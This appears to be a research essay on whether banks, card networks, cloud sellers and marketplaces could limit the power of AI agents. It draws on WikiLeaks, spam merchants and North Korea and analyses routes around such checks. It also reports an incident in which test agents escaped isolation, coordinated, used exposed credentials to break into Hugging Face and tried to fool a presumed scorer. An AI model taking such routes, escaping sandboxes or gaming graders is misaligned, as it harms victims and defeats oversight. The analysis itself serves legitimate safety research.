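# Routes to power that need no bank, payment network or marketplace

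## What commercial gatekeepers check and what they never see

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. People who worry about what an agent might do unsupervised have looked for constraints outside the software, and commerce is one candidate. Much of what people do involves a counterparty, the other side of a transaction, such as a bank, a cloud seller or a shop. Counterparties can refuse to deal, and one whose refusal can stop an activity is called a commercial gatekeeper.

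Some harmful activities need no seller. Hacking is the clearest example, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. An agent might also copy itself onto other people's machines, rely on stolen or free services, persuade people to help, or accept authority that people give it. The evidence on how much an agent could do without going through the gatekeepers consists of cases from 2010 to 2026. Some involve only human actors, because banks and card companies were refusing people long before agents existed. The questions for each case are what the actor needed, how the actor got it, and whether a commercial refusal could have stopped the actor.

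### Capability, power and the hope of refusal

The hope that refusal will contain agents draws on the division of intelligence into capability and power that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Capability is what a system can do when somebody gives it the means, and power is "the ability to modify one's environment". The two can easily differ in people. *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin had a state at his disposal, which tests of reasoning don't measure.

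Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence as two causal steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. Society can intervene at either step. People who expect superintelligence tend to give up on the first and work on alignment, so that AI systems will act in human interests however powerful they become. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can intervene at the first step and stop capability from turning into dangerous power.

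Their reasons concern how organisations adopt technology. A system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A robot sent out for paperclips that tried to steal them would be shut down and redesigned immediately. Existing institutional controls, "from financial controls to safety regulations", add further protection. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the same two authors' restatement of September 2025, argues more generally that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own technical design.

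From there it is a short step to a stronger argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not themselves make. To change anything an agent needs resources, other people own those resources and sell them, and sellers can refuse. An agent that nobody will deal with therefore stays weak, however able it is. The essay comes nearest to this on biological weapons, where its authors would put the defence at procurement and screening, the stage at which someone tries to obtain the materials. (Their general policy is resilience, which is a broader idea than refusing to sell.)

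The stronger argument holds only if the resources must be bought and sellers can tell whom to refuse. Whether sellers can tell depends on what they check.

### What each gatekeeper checks, and when it can refuse

Banks have the most formal duties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering, and CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as its Caribbean counterpart publishes it, covers what banks must find out about customers. It rules out anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. A bank taking on a customer has to:

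- identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent documents or data;
- find out who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person who stands behind a company or other legal arrangement;
- understand what the account is for;
- keep watching transactions afterwards for consistency with what it knows of the customer, including, where necessary, the source of the funds.

If someone acts on the customer's behalf, the bank must identify that person too and verify the authorisation.

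An AI agent has no passport and is not a legal person, so it cannot pass the first check as itself. It would need a front, either a human or a company with a human behind it. The beneficial-owner check is meant to expose fronts, and the standard lists nominee shareholders and needlessly complex ownership among the signs of higher risk. The check may not work as well against a human who willingly lends a name, because that person's papers would be genuine.

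A bank that cannot complete its checks on a customer must refuse to open the account or carry out the transaction, or end the relationship, and it should consider reporting the customer to the authorities. But a bank that suspects money laundering does not always refuse. If it reasonably believes that further checks would alert the customer, it may skip them and file a report, which its staff must not disclose.

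The standard allows some exceptions. For a person who is not a regular customer, one-off transactions below 15,000 dollars or euros do not trigger the checks unless they are linked, look suspicious or fall under the separate rules for wire transfers. Countries may also let a bank finish verifying an identity after business has begun, for instance when it never meets the customer in person, provided it manages the risk. American law is also flexible. A rule that the U.S. Treasury and other regulators issued in 2003 requires banks to verify identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", keep records, and compare names with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* shows that the rule was still in force in July 2026. Stricter checks can hurt people who have few identity documents. FATF (2025) amended its notes on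 Recommendation 10 to support financial inclusion, as about 1.4 billion people still lacked a bank account.

A card network such as Visa or Mastercard usually has no direct dealings with the shopper. The shopper's bank checks the shopper's identity before issuing the card, the shop's bank vets the shop, and the network sets rules for both banks, including rules about what shops may sell. The banks can refuse a person who applies for a card or a business that applies to accept them. The shopper's bank also approves or declines each purchase within seconds, based largely on whether the payment resembles fraud. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) gives an example from the chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub. A purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server's internet address, without the usual signs of a human using a website, looks suspicious.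 The same purchase is routine for an agent running an errand for its owner.

Cloud sellers, who rent out computing power by the hour, mostly apply their own terms of service, which prohibit uses such as attacking other computers or sending spam. They typically ask for an email address, a phone number and a working payment card, so they rely on the bank's earlier identity check. A seller can turn a customer away at sign-up, or later when the customer asks for a larger allowance of expensive processors. It can also suspend an account, usually after an unpaid bill, a complaint or unusual traffic, but it does not ordinarily inspect what its customers run.

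Marketplaces check sellers more closely than buyers. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the bank, tax and contact details of sellers who reach 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within twelve months. A marketplace can reject a registration, remove a listing that breaks its rules, hold back a payout or close an account. A buyer with a valid card faces far fewer checks, including one hiring people on a freelancing site.

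These arrangements developed around human customers. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June 2026 that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. The industry's answer is called "know your agent". Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, as saying that a bank would have to establish who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. In September 2026 Ant's international arm began working with Visa and Mastercard on a common way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents.

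Early versions are running. In a J.P. Morgan pilot that Daly describes, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in a Frankfurt deposit account under a digitally signed mandate. When it asked for a currency trade, the bank's own agent verified its identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate, a stricter check than most human customers face. The bank's agent could then execute the trade, pass it to a human or deny it.

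But it applies to agents that declare themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, warns that other agents will work through the customer's ordinary browser, app or device session and "may be indistinguishable from the customer". For those agents, Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself, such as with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, or a way to undo the action. The FinteqHub executive expects agents to pay only with prior human approval until payment systems widely adopt agent checks. Loosemore, writing three months earlier, already saw agents beginning to pay autonomously "at the margins". The executive's forecast fits the declared agents in the pilots better than it fits software clicking through a logged-in account.

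### Five inputs and three ways of getting them

An actor's needs vary, but five inputs cover most of them: computing power, access to systems, an audience, human labour and money. An actor can get each in three ways.

In an own-name purchase, the agent or a front for it is the customer, and the gatekeeper can refuse it. With a borrowed customer, someone else is the customer, and the agent uses their account, which it has stolen, been lent or been authorized to use. With no purchase, that step involves no sale for a gatekeeper to refuse.

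The last two differ in whether the step produces a bill. An API key is a credential (a password, token or key that proves to a computer system that the holder may enter) that lets a program use a paid online service and charges the use to the key's owner. An agent that steals one is using another customer's account, so the service is still making sales and could still cut the account off. An agent that runs on a hacked office computer has bought nothing and caused nobody else to buy anything except some electricity, and the shop that sold the computer years earlier can't stop it.

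Suppose an agent has an ordinary, lawful project. It wants to publish an online leaflet against a bypass that a town council is planning, and a residents' group also opposes the bypass.

| Input | Own-name purchase | Borrowed customer | No purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power, to run the model that writes the text | Rents a server through a front company | Uses the residents' group's API key | Runs a freely downloadable model on a supporter's existing computer |
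| Access to systems, to put the leaflet online | Buys a web address and hosting | Logs in to the group's paid website | Opens a free blog |
| An audience | Buys advertisements | Uses the group's paid mailing service | Posts in local forums and hopes that readers pass it on |
| Human labour, to check facts and translate | Hires a freelancer | Passes the work to the group's paid designer | Asks for volunteers |
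| Money | Opens an account through the front and collects donations | Spends from the group's account | Does without, or takes cryptocurrency |

The downloadable model in the first row is open-weight, which means its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are public and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Of the five, money is useful mainly for buying the other four. An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission, but turning the coins into money in a bank usually requires an exchange, which can refuse.

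How much a gatekeeper sees of the project depends on the column, and in the last one the bank sees nothing. If the front company pays for everything, the bank, the host and the advertising platform each get a chance to ask who is behind it. If the agent uses the residents' group's accounts, those companies see a customer they approved long ago. CFATF's text lets a bank rely on its earlier identity check unless something gives it doubts, such as a marked change in how the customer uses the account. Spending a few pounds on mailing leaflets would hardly count as a marked change.

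The last column is easier to fill here than it would be for many other projects because the leaflet is cheap. It would contain far less for an agent that needed ten thousand specialised processors for a month.

Free services have gatekeepers too. A blog host or forum may require a working email address or phone number, set a puzzle meant to stop bots, limit how often a new account can post, and ban anyone who breaks the rules. Its moderators can also read what an account publishes, which a bank never does. But no card links the account to a person whom a bank has identified, so a banned user can often return with a new email address, although phone numbers and device records make that harder. These services can still shut an agent out, but they don't do it by refusing a sale, so their checks don't help a plan that relies on banks and card networks.

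### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is how far commercial gatekeepers can prevent a route, limit its scale or end it afterwards. People who claim that refusal "works" or "fails" often conflate these three effects.

Gatekeepers could prevent the leaflet only by blocking every way to get at least one essential input. Rejecting the front company at sign-up is not enough while a free blog remains available.

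Limiting an operation's scale is easier than stopping it. If the advertising platform requires proof of identity and the agent has none, the leaflet might reach three hundred forum readers instead of thirty thousand households. That could prevent most of the harm where harm grows with scale, but it helps much less where a single success does the damage, such as a break-in that yields the one file the intruder wanted.

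A gatekeeper can stop an activity that has already begun only if the activity still needs something the gatekeeper supplies. A host can suspend a paid website the day it receives a complaint, and a card issuer can cancel a stolen card once the owner notices the charges, but neither can recall copies of a leaflet that readers have already saved.

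## WikiLeaks, spam merchants and North Korea: what cutting off payments stopped

Banks and card networks have refused service to WikiLeaks, spam merchants and North Korea. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, relied on donations. Spam merchants, whose trade was illegal, had to collect card payments from the people who answered their emails. North Korea wants fuel, machinery and weapons parts that other countries may not legally sell to it. The refusals cost all three money, but nearly ended only one line of business, the sale of counterfeit software.

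### WikiLeaks after December 2010

WikiLeaks began publishing cables from American embassies on 28 November 2010 and soon lost most of the companies that served it. Amazon, which rented it web servers, removed the site on 1 December. PayPal stopped handling its donations a few days later. Visa and MasterCard followed on 7 December, according to Silicon UK, and Western Union and Bank of America joined them. No court had ordered the card networks to act. In October 2011, WikiLeaks argued that the American government itself had found no lawful grounds for a financial blockade (quoted in The World, 2016). Each company gave its own reasons, according to the Associated Press (2011). The columnist Wasserman (2011) endorsed a newspaper reader's view that the West had privatised censorship.

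Losing Amazon made almost no difference to readers. WikiLeaks moved to hosts in Europe, and when the firm that handled its web address also dropped it, the site came back under a Swiss address within hours. More than a thousand volunteers put copies on their own servers. The cables were text, which takes up little space, and readers could use a copy as easily as the original.

The money was harder to replace. Julian Assange, WikiLeaks' founder, told a press conference in London on 24 October 2011 that the blockade had destroyed 95 per cent of the organisation's revenue. That figure depends on his guess about what donors would otherwise have given. In support of it, his spokesman told the Associated Press that donations had averaged more than 100,000 euros a month in 2010 and between 6,000 and 7,000 in 2011, a fall of at least 93 per cent. Donations would probably have dropped somewhat anyway,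 because 2010 was the year of WikiLeaks' biggest releases. But even if they would have halved without the blockade, it still took more than four-fifths of what was left.

At the same press conference Assange suspended publishing so that the staff could raise money. Common Dreams (2011) reported that WikiLeaks was running on its cash reserves, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business* reported that it needed $3.5 million for the coming year. Assange expected to have to close by the new year if the companies did not relent. They did not, but WikiLeaks stayed open and resumed publishing in less than six weeks, releasing documents on 1 December 2011 about companies that sell surveillance equipment. In February 2012 it began publishing emails from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and said it had more than five million of them.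 It published emails from the Democratic National Committee during the 2016 American presidential election, and documents about the CIA's hacking tools in 2017.

It is hard to say how much the missing money held WikiLeaks back in between. Staff who left in 2010 had taken its system for receiving leaks with them, and WikiLeaks did not open a replacement until 2015. Assange was fighting extradition for much of that time, from June 2012 inside Ecuador's embassy in London. Because of these troubles, WikiLeaks might have published less even with the money.

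I think WikiLeaks survived because little of its work involved buying anything. Sources gave it documents, newspapers brought it readers, and volunteers did much of the labour. Money was the only one of the five inputs that the companies could take away, and WikiLeaks could get by on very little for a while.

WikiLeaks also found ways to get some of the money back. In Iceland, a company called DataCell had arranged to collect card donations for it through Valitor, which handled Visa and MasterCard payments. Valitor closed the channel in July 2011, a day after it opened. DataCell sued for breach of contract and won, and in April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the ruling, which required Valitor to reopen the channel or pay 800,000 krónur a day. A complaint to the European Commission accusing Visa and MasterCard of breaking competition law brought no such result. The Icelandic case matters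 to anyone who relies on gatekeepers because it shows that a company can't always end a contract when a customer becomes unpopular.

By then, donors in America had another way to get money to WikiLeaks. In December 2012 its supporters, including the Pentagon Papers leaker Daniel Ellsberg, founded the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which took card donations in its own name and passed them on. WikiLeaks was openly using the foundation's access to card payments. The card networks could have refused the foundation too, but they would have had to explain why they were cutting off an American charity.

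### Spam merchants and their banks

Valitor also handled payments for sellers of counterfeit drugs and software. In *Priceless*, a study of how such sellers collected their money, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) traced four of their test purchases to it. The sellers belonged to affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. Independent advertisers brought in the customers, often by spam, and earned a commission of about 40 per cent on each drug sale. Many of them sent the spam from botnets, networks of hijacked computers.

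An overlapping team had already looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped pages with nearly identical text. From these groups, the researchers identified 45 programmes selling drugs, replica luxury goods and software. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer let them see which bank had requested the money on the seller's behalf. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases and completed 56. All but seven of those orders arrived.

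A single order could involve businesses in five countries. An email of 27 October 2010 advertising Viagra led to a web address registered in Russia and a shop on a server in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and a supplier in Chennai, India, mailed the product, which arrived ten days later.

There were many hosts and web-address sellers, but only 13 banks had handled the 76 authorised purchases, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. That percentage measures advertising, so the banks' share of the takings could have been somewhat different. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each bank by how much spam advertised its customers' shops, and assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which their repeat purchases mostly confirmed.

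A seller who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, and hijacked computers in Asia, which could relay traffic to a hidden server, cost $5 to $10 per thousand. A merchant account, which lets a shop accept cards, was much harder to replace. Getting one normally took days or weeks of checks, and the researchers could find no middleman who would supply one in less than five days. Most Western shoppers also used one of only two card networks. The researchers kept ordering for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that they had not seen before.

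Levchenko and colleagues proposed that the banks which issue cards to Americans should refuse to pay a short list of sellers' banks. They doubted that pressure on the sellers' banks would work, because merchants could probably open new accounts faster than anyone could close the old ones. Card networks and brand owners tried putting pressure on the sellers' banks in 2011, and it worked better than the researchers had expected. The owner of a copied brand placed an undercover order and reported it to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank and demanded that it act or be fined. McCoy and colleagues found that in all but a handful of cases the account fell out of use within 30 days.

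Sellers who lost their accounts often lost money too. Banks that took on such customers commonly held back 10 per cent of their revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a merchant forced out could forfeit all the money held, in many cases over a million dollars.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes for over two years and placed 676 orders, of which 429 went through. They also had records of about 170 complaints. The most determined campaign came from a large software manufacturer, which began targeting every programme selling counterfeit software in November 2011. It complained again whenever one found a new bank. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a way to take payments. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era." OEM was the trade's name for its software. A week later, a post reported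 that all such programmes had closed.

The purchase records are less dramatic. They show what happened when the team next ordered from a programme after one of its merchant accounts had fallen out of use:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
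| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

For software, complaints roughly doubled the share of accounts after which no purchase worked, but this rests on six accounts out of sixteen. For pharmacies, the share was lower after a complaint than without one, so complaints mostly moved pharmacies from bank to bank. Some purchases failed because sellers had learned to spot undercover buyers and turn them away, not because of payment trouble. The claim that the counterfeit software trade collapsed therefore depends a good deal on what sellers told their own advertisers. I find those statements fairly convincing, because a programme that sends its advertisers elsewhere may never get them back. Two software programmes survived by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products and still selling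 everyone else's, which left that manufacturer with no standing to complain.

Pharmacies that stayed in business found it harder to sell. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers to check their orders, and some demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. After one of them introduced photo identification, an advertiser reported that only about a tenth of orders were going through. Others disguised drug payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. Close to 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 per cent carried a false one. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards had little success, perhaps because shoppers who find the payment awkward can go to another shop.

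Few other parts of the spam business gave banks this much leverage. Spammers took their computing power and audience from hijacked machines, which no bank could prevent. They were vulnerable because they wanted money from millions of ordinary people, who paid by card. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that interfering with payments also limited what services that knock websites offline for a fee could do, although flooding a website with traffic requires no payment.

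### North Korea's thefts and what it can do with the money

North Korea has been cut off more widely than any website or spam merchant. UN Security Council resolutions forbid other countries to buy its coal, textiles or seafood or to sell it weapons or industrial machinery, and they cap sales of refined fuel to it. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, shut out the last North Korean banks in 2017. That year the Security Council also forbade governments to let North Koreans earn income in their countries and required them to send the workers home by 2019.

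Many governments didn't. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report on North Korea (the DPRK) by the eleven-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, gives estimates of between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans working abroad. They earned the state between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and it confiscates 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. The wide ranges suggest that outsiders know little about these workers.

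Most of these people do ordinary work, and the ones in Russia earn an average of $7,500 a year. The same team says a computer specialist can earn up to $10,000 a month by taking a remote job under a false name. Fortune (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, reported that thousands of North Koreans in China, Russia and elsewhere use American identities to get such jobs. CrowdStrike saw the scheme double in volume in 2025. In *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, Greig (2026) describes how the worker steals or buys an identity, and an American keeps the employer's laptop at home so that the worker seems to be logging in from the United States. The FBI has warned that recruiters now look for Americans short of money who will host a laptop or sit an interview for a fee.

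An employer would refuse to hire a North Korean, but the person on its payroll appears to be someone else with real identity documents. Governments find some of these fronts afterwards. In October 2026 American investigators disrupted dozens of these laptop collections in Texas, and on the 28th the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and one organisation, according to its *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Two Russians among them allegedly laundered about $3.5 million each.

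Theft brings in far more. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to an American government statement in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Most of that came from a single $1.4 billion theft from the Dubai exchange Bybit. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). That theft was about three times the 2025 total and makes up nearly half of the $13 billion or more that the analysis company Chainalysis attributes to suspected North Korean hacks since 2021 (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

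Breaking in does not require a seller's consent. Binance at first traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and later found further points of entry. The FBI has described the steps of a separate North Korean campaign, which took more than $400 million over 18 months:

- The hackers take over one victim's accounts on services such as Telegram or LinkedIn.
- They use the old chats to write a convincing invitation to a video call and send it to the victim's contacts.
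- During the call they play recordings of earlier victims, pretend that the sound has failed and offer a "fix" that installs spying software.
- They steal the new victim's cryptocurrency and start again with that person's contacts.

The hackers get almost everything they need from their victims, each of whom gives them an audience and an account that other people already trust. But the campaign also used some cloud servers, which the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted in November 2026.

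Using the stolen coins is harder than taking them, and at this stage other people can hinder even a thief by refusing to cooperate. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that several cryptocurrency platforms had frozen $2.7 billion of the Binance money by 12 November 2026, and that American courts had authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion of that. A Justice Department official called the amount stopped "about half". It is nearer 43 per cent, which is still a large share to stop in two weeks.

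The other $3.6 billion was harder to catch. The analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets in the first days, with the launderers moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder thought they were using ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent. A wallet could pass a check in the morning and receive stolen money a few hours later. Several trading platforms responded to the FBI's appeal by saying that their systems are decentralised and that they have no way to stop anyone.

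North Korea may not have owned the money by then. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks its hackers, told Greig that the group responsible usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese criminals for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. They are also counterparties, but they are unlikely to refuse because they make their living from customers that banks turn away. The sanctions mainly affect the price they charge, which outsiders don't know.

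Even with clean money, North Korea needs someone to sell and ship it machine tools and fuel, and someone at a port to let them through. It can often rely on its neighbours for this. China hosts between 20,000 and 70,000 North Korean workers. Russia brings in others on student visas and employs some of them in drone factories, the monitoring team found. Sanctions have surely made the country poorer than it would be with open trade, and they have made its weapons programmes more expensive, but they haven't stopped them.

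### How far an AI agent resembles them

Exclusion did the most damage to those who had to trade. Sellers of counterfeit software depended on customers' payments, and many closed after losing access to the card networks. North Korea has to buy goods, so others can refuse to deal with it at any stage up to the port. WikiLeaks gave its documents away and hackers steal what they want, so neither publishing nor breaking in depended on a sale that someone could refuse. Banks could only leave WikiLeaks with less money and make the hackers' loot harder to spend.

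An agent that wanted to publish something would be in much the same position as WikiLeaks, and perhaps a better one, because it has no salaries to pay. But it would stop running without computing power, whereas WikiLeaks' staff could work unpaid for a month. It would also lack WikiLeaks' supporters, at least at first. People made those thousand copies because they thought WikiLeaks was in the right. The lawsuit in Iceland and the foundation in America both depended on people who could sign contracts and go to court, which an agent can do only through someone else.

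The spam studies apply best to an agent that tries to support itself by selling to the public. It would need a merchant account, and therefore a front, and it would lose the account once a few undercover purchases had exposed what it was selling. Writing applications quickly wouldn't help much if the bank still took two weeks to check them. But the evidence is from 2010 to 2012, and it concerns shoppers who could easily go elsewhere. Closing merchant accounts wouldn't do much against an agent that extorted money, because its victims couldn't go elsewhere and would put up with an awkward way of paying. Nor would it do much against an agent that sold lawful work, such as programming, since no brand owner would have grounds to complain. The determined effort against counterfeit software came from a company that was losing sales to it, and perhaps nobody would have as strong a reason to pursue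 an agent that writes decent code under a borrowed name.

North Korea is the weakest guide to how long an agent could hold out. It has territory that foreign police can't enter, an army, about 26 million people whose labour it can command, and two powerful neighbours that tolerate or help it. A launderer who cheats North Korea loses a customer worth billions and may also have reason to fear violence. Cheating an agent is much less risky, because the agent has no history of past deals and no one it can send to retaliate.

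An agent could copy North Korea's methods more easily than its staying power. Stealing cryptocurrency mostly takes software and deception. Remote work under another person's name might suit an agent even better than a North Korean, because an agent needs no visa and can hold several jobs at once, although it too would want an American to host the laptop and appear at the interview. An agent also needs less than a state, since it has no use for missiles or fuel, and it could do a great deal with a sum that would be trivial for North Korea.

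If an agent stole $10 million, lost 43 per cent of it to freezes, as happened with the Binance money, and gave half of the rest to launderers, it would keep $2.85 million. That is enough to rent many processors, but the agent would still need a cloud seller to take the payment, or a customer of that seller willing to lend an account.

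## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack, but it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. There is no sign that the agents spent any money. The case shows what agents can obtain without buying anything, although these agents already had the computing power that most others would first have to find.

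Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The independent investigation drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

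### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be done in the intended way.

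Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline in an isolated test environment, but the agents got out onto the internet and found a way to leave messages for one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Impossible tasks seem to have prompted most of these exchanges. The 198 unsolved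 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have had a perfect score by handing in their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to find out how to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

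In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as a search for test solutions. The outside investigators put more emphasis on the scorer. Of the 100 agents they looked at that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. These figures are rough, because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely. Either way, the agents wanted information that nobody was selling, so a bank account would not have helped them get it.

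### What they reached, and how long each company took to notice

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible online. Early the next day, agents obtained confidential data from the company's production systems, which run its live service, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

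By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private datasets and many passwords and keys, including some for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They did less damage than their access allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions the company recorded achieved nothing. It also quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

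Hugging Face, which uses AI to sort its security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. It shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first got into its production systems, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI took a week longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On the 19th it received an alert about strange activity in its own research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this reply as the best detail of the story.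 OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on the 19th was internal, but OpenAI connected it with the break-in only by talking to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents that were passing messages and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents sent so much traffic to an internal service that it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

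### Where each input came from

The agents drew on a surprising number of other people's resources:

| What the agents used | Whose it was | How they got it | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors to run the models | OpenAI | OpenAI was running the test | Lent by OpenAI |
| Hugging Face user accounts | Individual users | Credentials exposed online | Borrowed customer |
| Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face | Software flaws, then credentials found inside | No purchase |
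| A rented machine at Modal, a cloud company | A Modal customer | The customer had left it open to anyone | Borrowed customer |
| A storage account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1 | One of its users | Credentials exposed online | Borrowed customer |
| Sites for pasting text, and similar web tools | Their operators | Open to the public | No purchase |
| Labour | Other agents | Messages | No purchase |

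Computing power was by far the most valuable item. OpenAI said the models used a "substantial amount of inference compute", meaning processor time for running them, just to reach the internet, but it gave no figure. The outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have AI models read and analyse the agents' records, so the original runs were probably expensive too. If OpenAI rents some of those processors, the cloud company's customer was OpenAI itself, which was running a test it had approved and would have passed any identity check.

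The rented machine at Modal was the agents' main base outside OpenAI. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents did not breach Modal's own platform. Modal had presumably accepted this customer in the ordinary way, and would have billed the customer for whatever the agents ran there.

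The agents got storage in a similar way, keeping data, stolen credentials and hacking tools in the account at Organization 1 from 9 to 13 July. They also left files in public Hugging Face datasets. By late July OpenAI had counted four accounts on four services that its agents had entered during the incident. The agents used one as a relay and one to store data, and only read from the other two. They did not break into any accounts to use the free web tools.

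OpenAI says the agents started with 14 Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. Neither explains the difference, but it matters little here because the agents needed only one account that could upload a dataset to begin the intrusion.

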